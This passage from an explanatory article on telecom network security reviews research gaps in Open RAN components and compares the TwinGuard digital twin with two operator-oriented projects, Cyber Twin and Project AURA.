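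The catalogue is selective, so a zero does not prove that nobody has studied a component. The number of threats is also a poor measure of danger, since E2 has only two but researchers have repeatedly crashed software through it. F1 and E1 may have no listed threats partly because 3GPP, the older standards body, defines them, but the imbalance is still large.

Researchers study the near-real-time controller more than any other component, largely because anyone can download one and attack it on an ordinary computer. A realistic management system or O-Cloud is expensive and hard to reproduce. TwinGuard fits this pattern, since its test attack, a subscription flood, targets the controller using free software.

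The neglected parts matter to TwinGuard too. The O-Cloud hosts the near-real-time controller, so an attacker who took over the O-Cloud could probably switch off any defence running on the controller. The framework's developers recommend that researchers spend less time on new ways to fool AI models and more on distributed units and internal links.

### Two projects closer to operators

Cyber Twin, another digital twin for telecoms security, maps an operator's equipment and software, the services that depend on them, and their known security flaws. TwinGuard instead imitates the network's behaviour from one moment to the next. Telia and Vodafone Germany developed Cyber Twin with Capgemini, NumoData and Trend Micro, and showed it at an industry event in 2026, according to the telecoms association TM Forum.

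When a security alarm arrives, AI agents use the map to work out which services and customers the problem could affect, how urgent it is and what to do about it. In the demonstration, the first seven steps ran automatically, and a person approved any final action that needed permission. The system also looked for vulnerable software and for equipment whose settings had changed, so it is more relevant than TwinGuard to an intrusion like Salt Typhoon, provided the map is up to date and includes the affected routers.

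The developers aim to cut the average time to detect and repair security problems by 50% to 70%. Two operators helped to build Cyber Twin, but TM Forum does not report that either uses it on its live network. It can still be useful before anyone trusts it to act alone.

Project AURA is at an earlier stage and has not yet announced any test results. *Project AURA targets security gaps in private 5G* (Daws, 2026) reported in November that the £2.4 million British project "will develop" an automated security layer for private 5G networks that serve critical national infrastructure and combine equipment from several vendors. The project also aims to give network managers a better view of activity on these networks. A private network is a sensible place to start because it has fewer cells than a national one and a single organisation can decide what runs on it.
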